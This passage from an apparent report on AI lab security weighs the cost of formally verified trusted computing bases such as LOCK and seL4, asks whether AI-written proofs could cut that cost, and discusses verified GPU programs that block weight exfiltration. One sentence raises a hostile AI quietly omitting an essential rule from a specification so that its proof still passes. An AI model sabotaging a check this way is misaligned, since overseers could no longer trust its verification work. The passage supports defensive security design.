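AI labs have few sets of weights to protect, but they have many other secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the methods and design knowledge that make models better. An employee can reveal some of these in a short conversation, and an outsider can learn others from a glance at a screen. RAND notes that this knowledge is spread across code, documents, messages and people. If a lab put labels on all of it, documents would tend to drift toward the highest label, as they did on compartmented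 workstations.

Labs also change their code every day. The SL5 rule that developers must test and sign all code before it enters an enclave would slow the people who study weights most closely, since they often choose their next experiment after seeing the last result. Officers in the Military Message Experiment refused strict label rules for much the same reason. If a lab's managers imposed the rules anyway, staff might move work to less protected systems or ask for so many exceptions that the boundary programs became large and hard to check.

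Money therefore seems a smaller obstacle for labs than it was for the old vendors. Delay and the need for output are still obstacles, which favors spending on a small, slowly changing boundary rather than on evaluating the whole cluster.

### Could AI-written proofs lower the cost?

The verification costs for LOCK and seL4 come from projects in which people wrote the proofs. An AI system could do some of that work without having to be trusted, because a separate program can check each step of a formal proof and reject the proof if a step is wrong. Reviewers would still have to trust the checker and read the statement being proved.

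LOCK's timesheets suggest a limit to how much labor AI could save. Only 18 percent of the hours for formal work went to proofs and covert channel analysis, and the rest went to writing the specification and matching it to the code. If AI had done all the proofs without human help, the project's recorded labor would have fallen by about 3 percent. AI might also help to write specifications, but a person would have to confirm that they described the right policy, because a hostile or careless AI could leave out an essential rule and the proof would still pass.

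The savings could be much larger for proofs that cover running code, as seL4's do. If AI reduced the forecast price of $200 a line to $20, proofs for a trusted computing base the size of LOCK's would cost about $2.3 million instead of $23 million. Cheaper proofs would also help with updates, since a lab could check a changed program again before installing it. Speed matters as much as price here, because the new proof would have to be finished within RAND's 21-day deadline. To test whether AI can produce such savings, a project would have to report the full cost per line for a kernel, including human review, and compare it with seL4's.

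A hostile program might combine several approved GPU operations to extract model weights, even if each operation is harmless alone. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that a lab could allow only larger GPU programs that it has verified against such combinations. These programs would be far smaller than a GPU driver, so the task would be manageable, and the lab would control their source code. The proof would still depend on the driver, firmware and chip behaving as the lab assumed.
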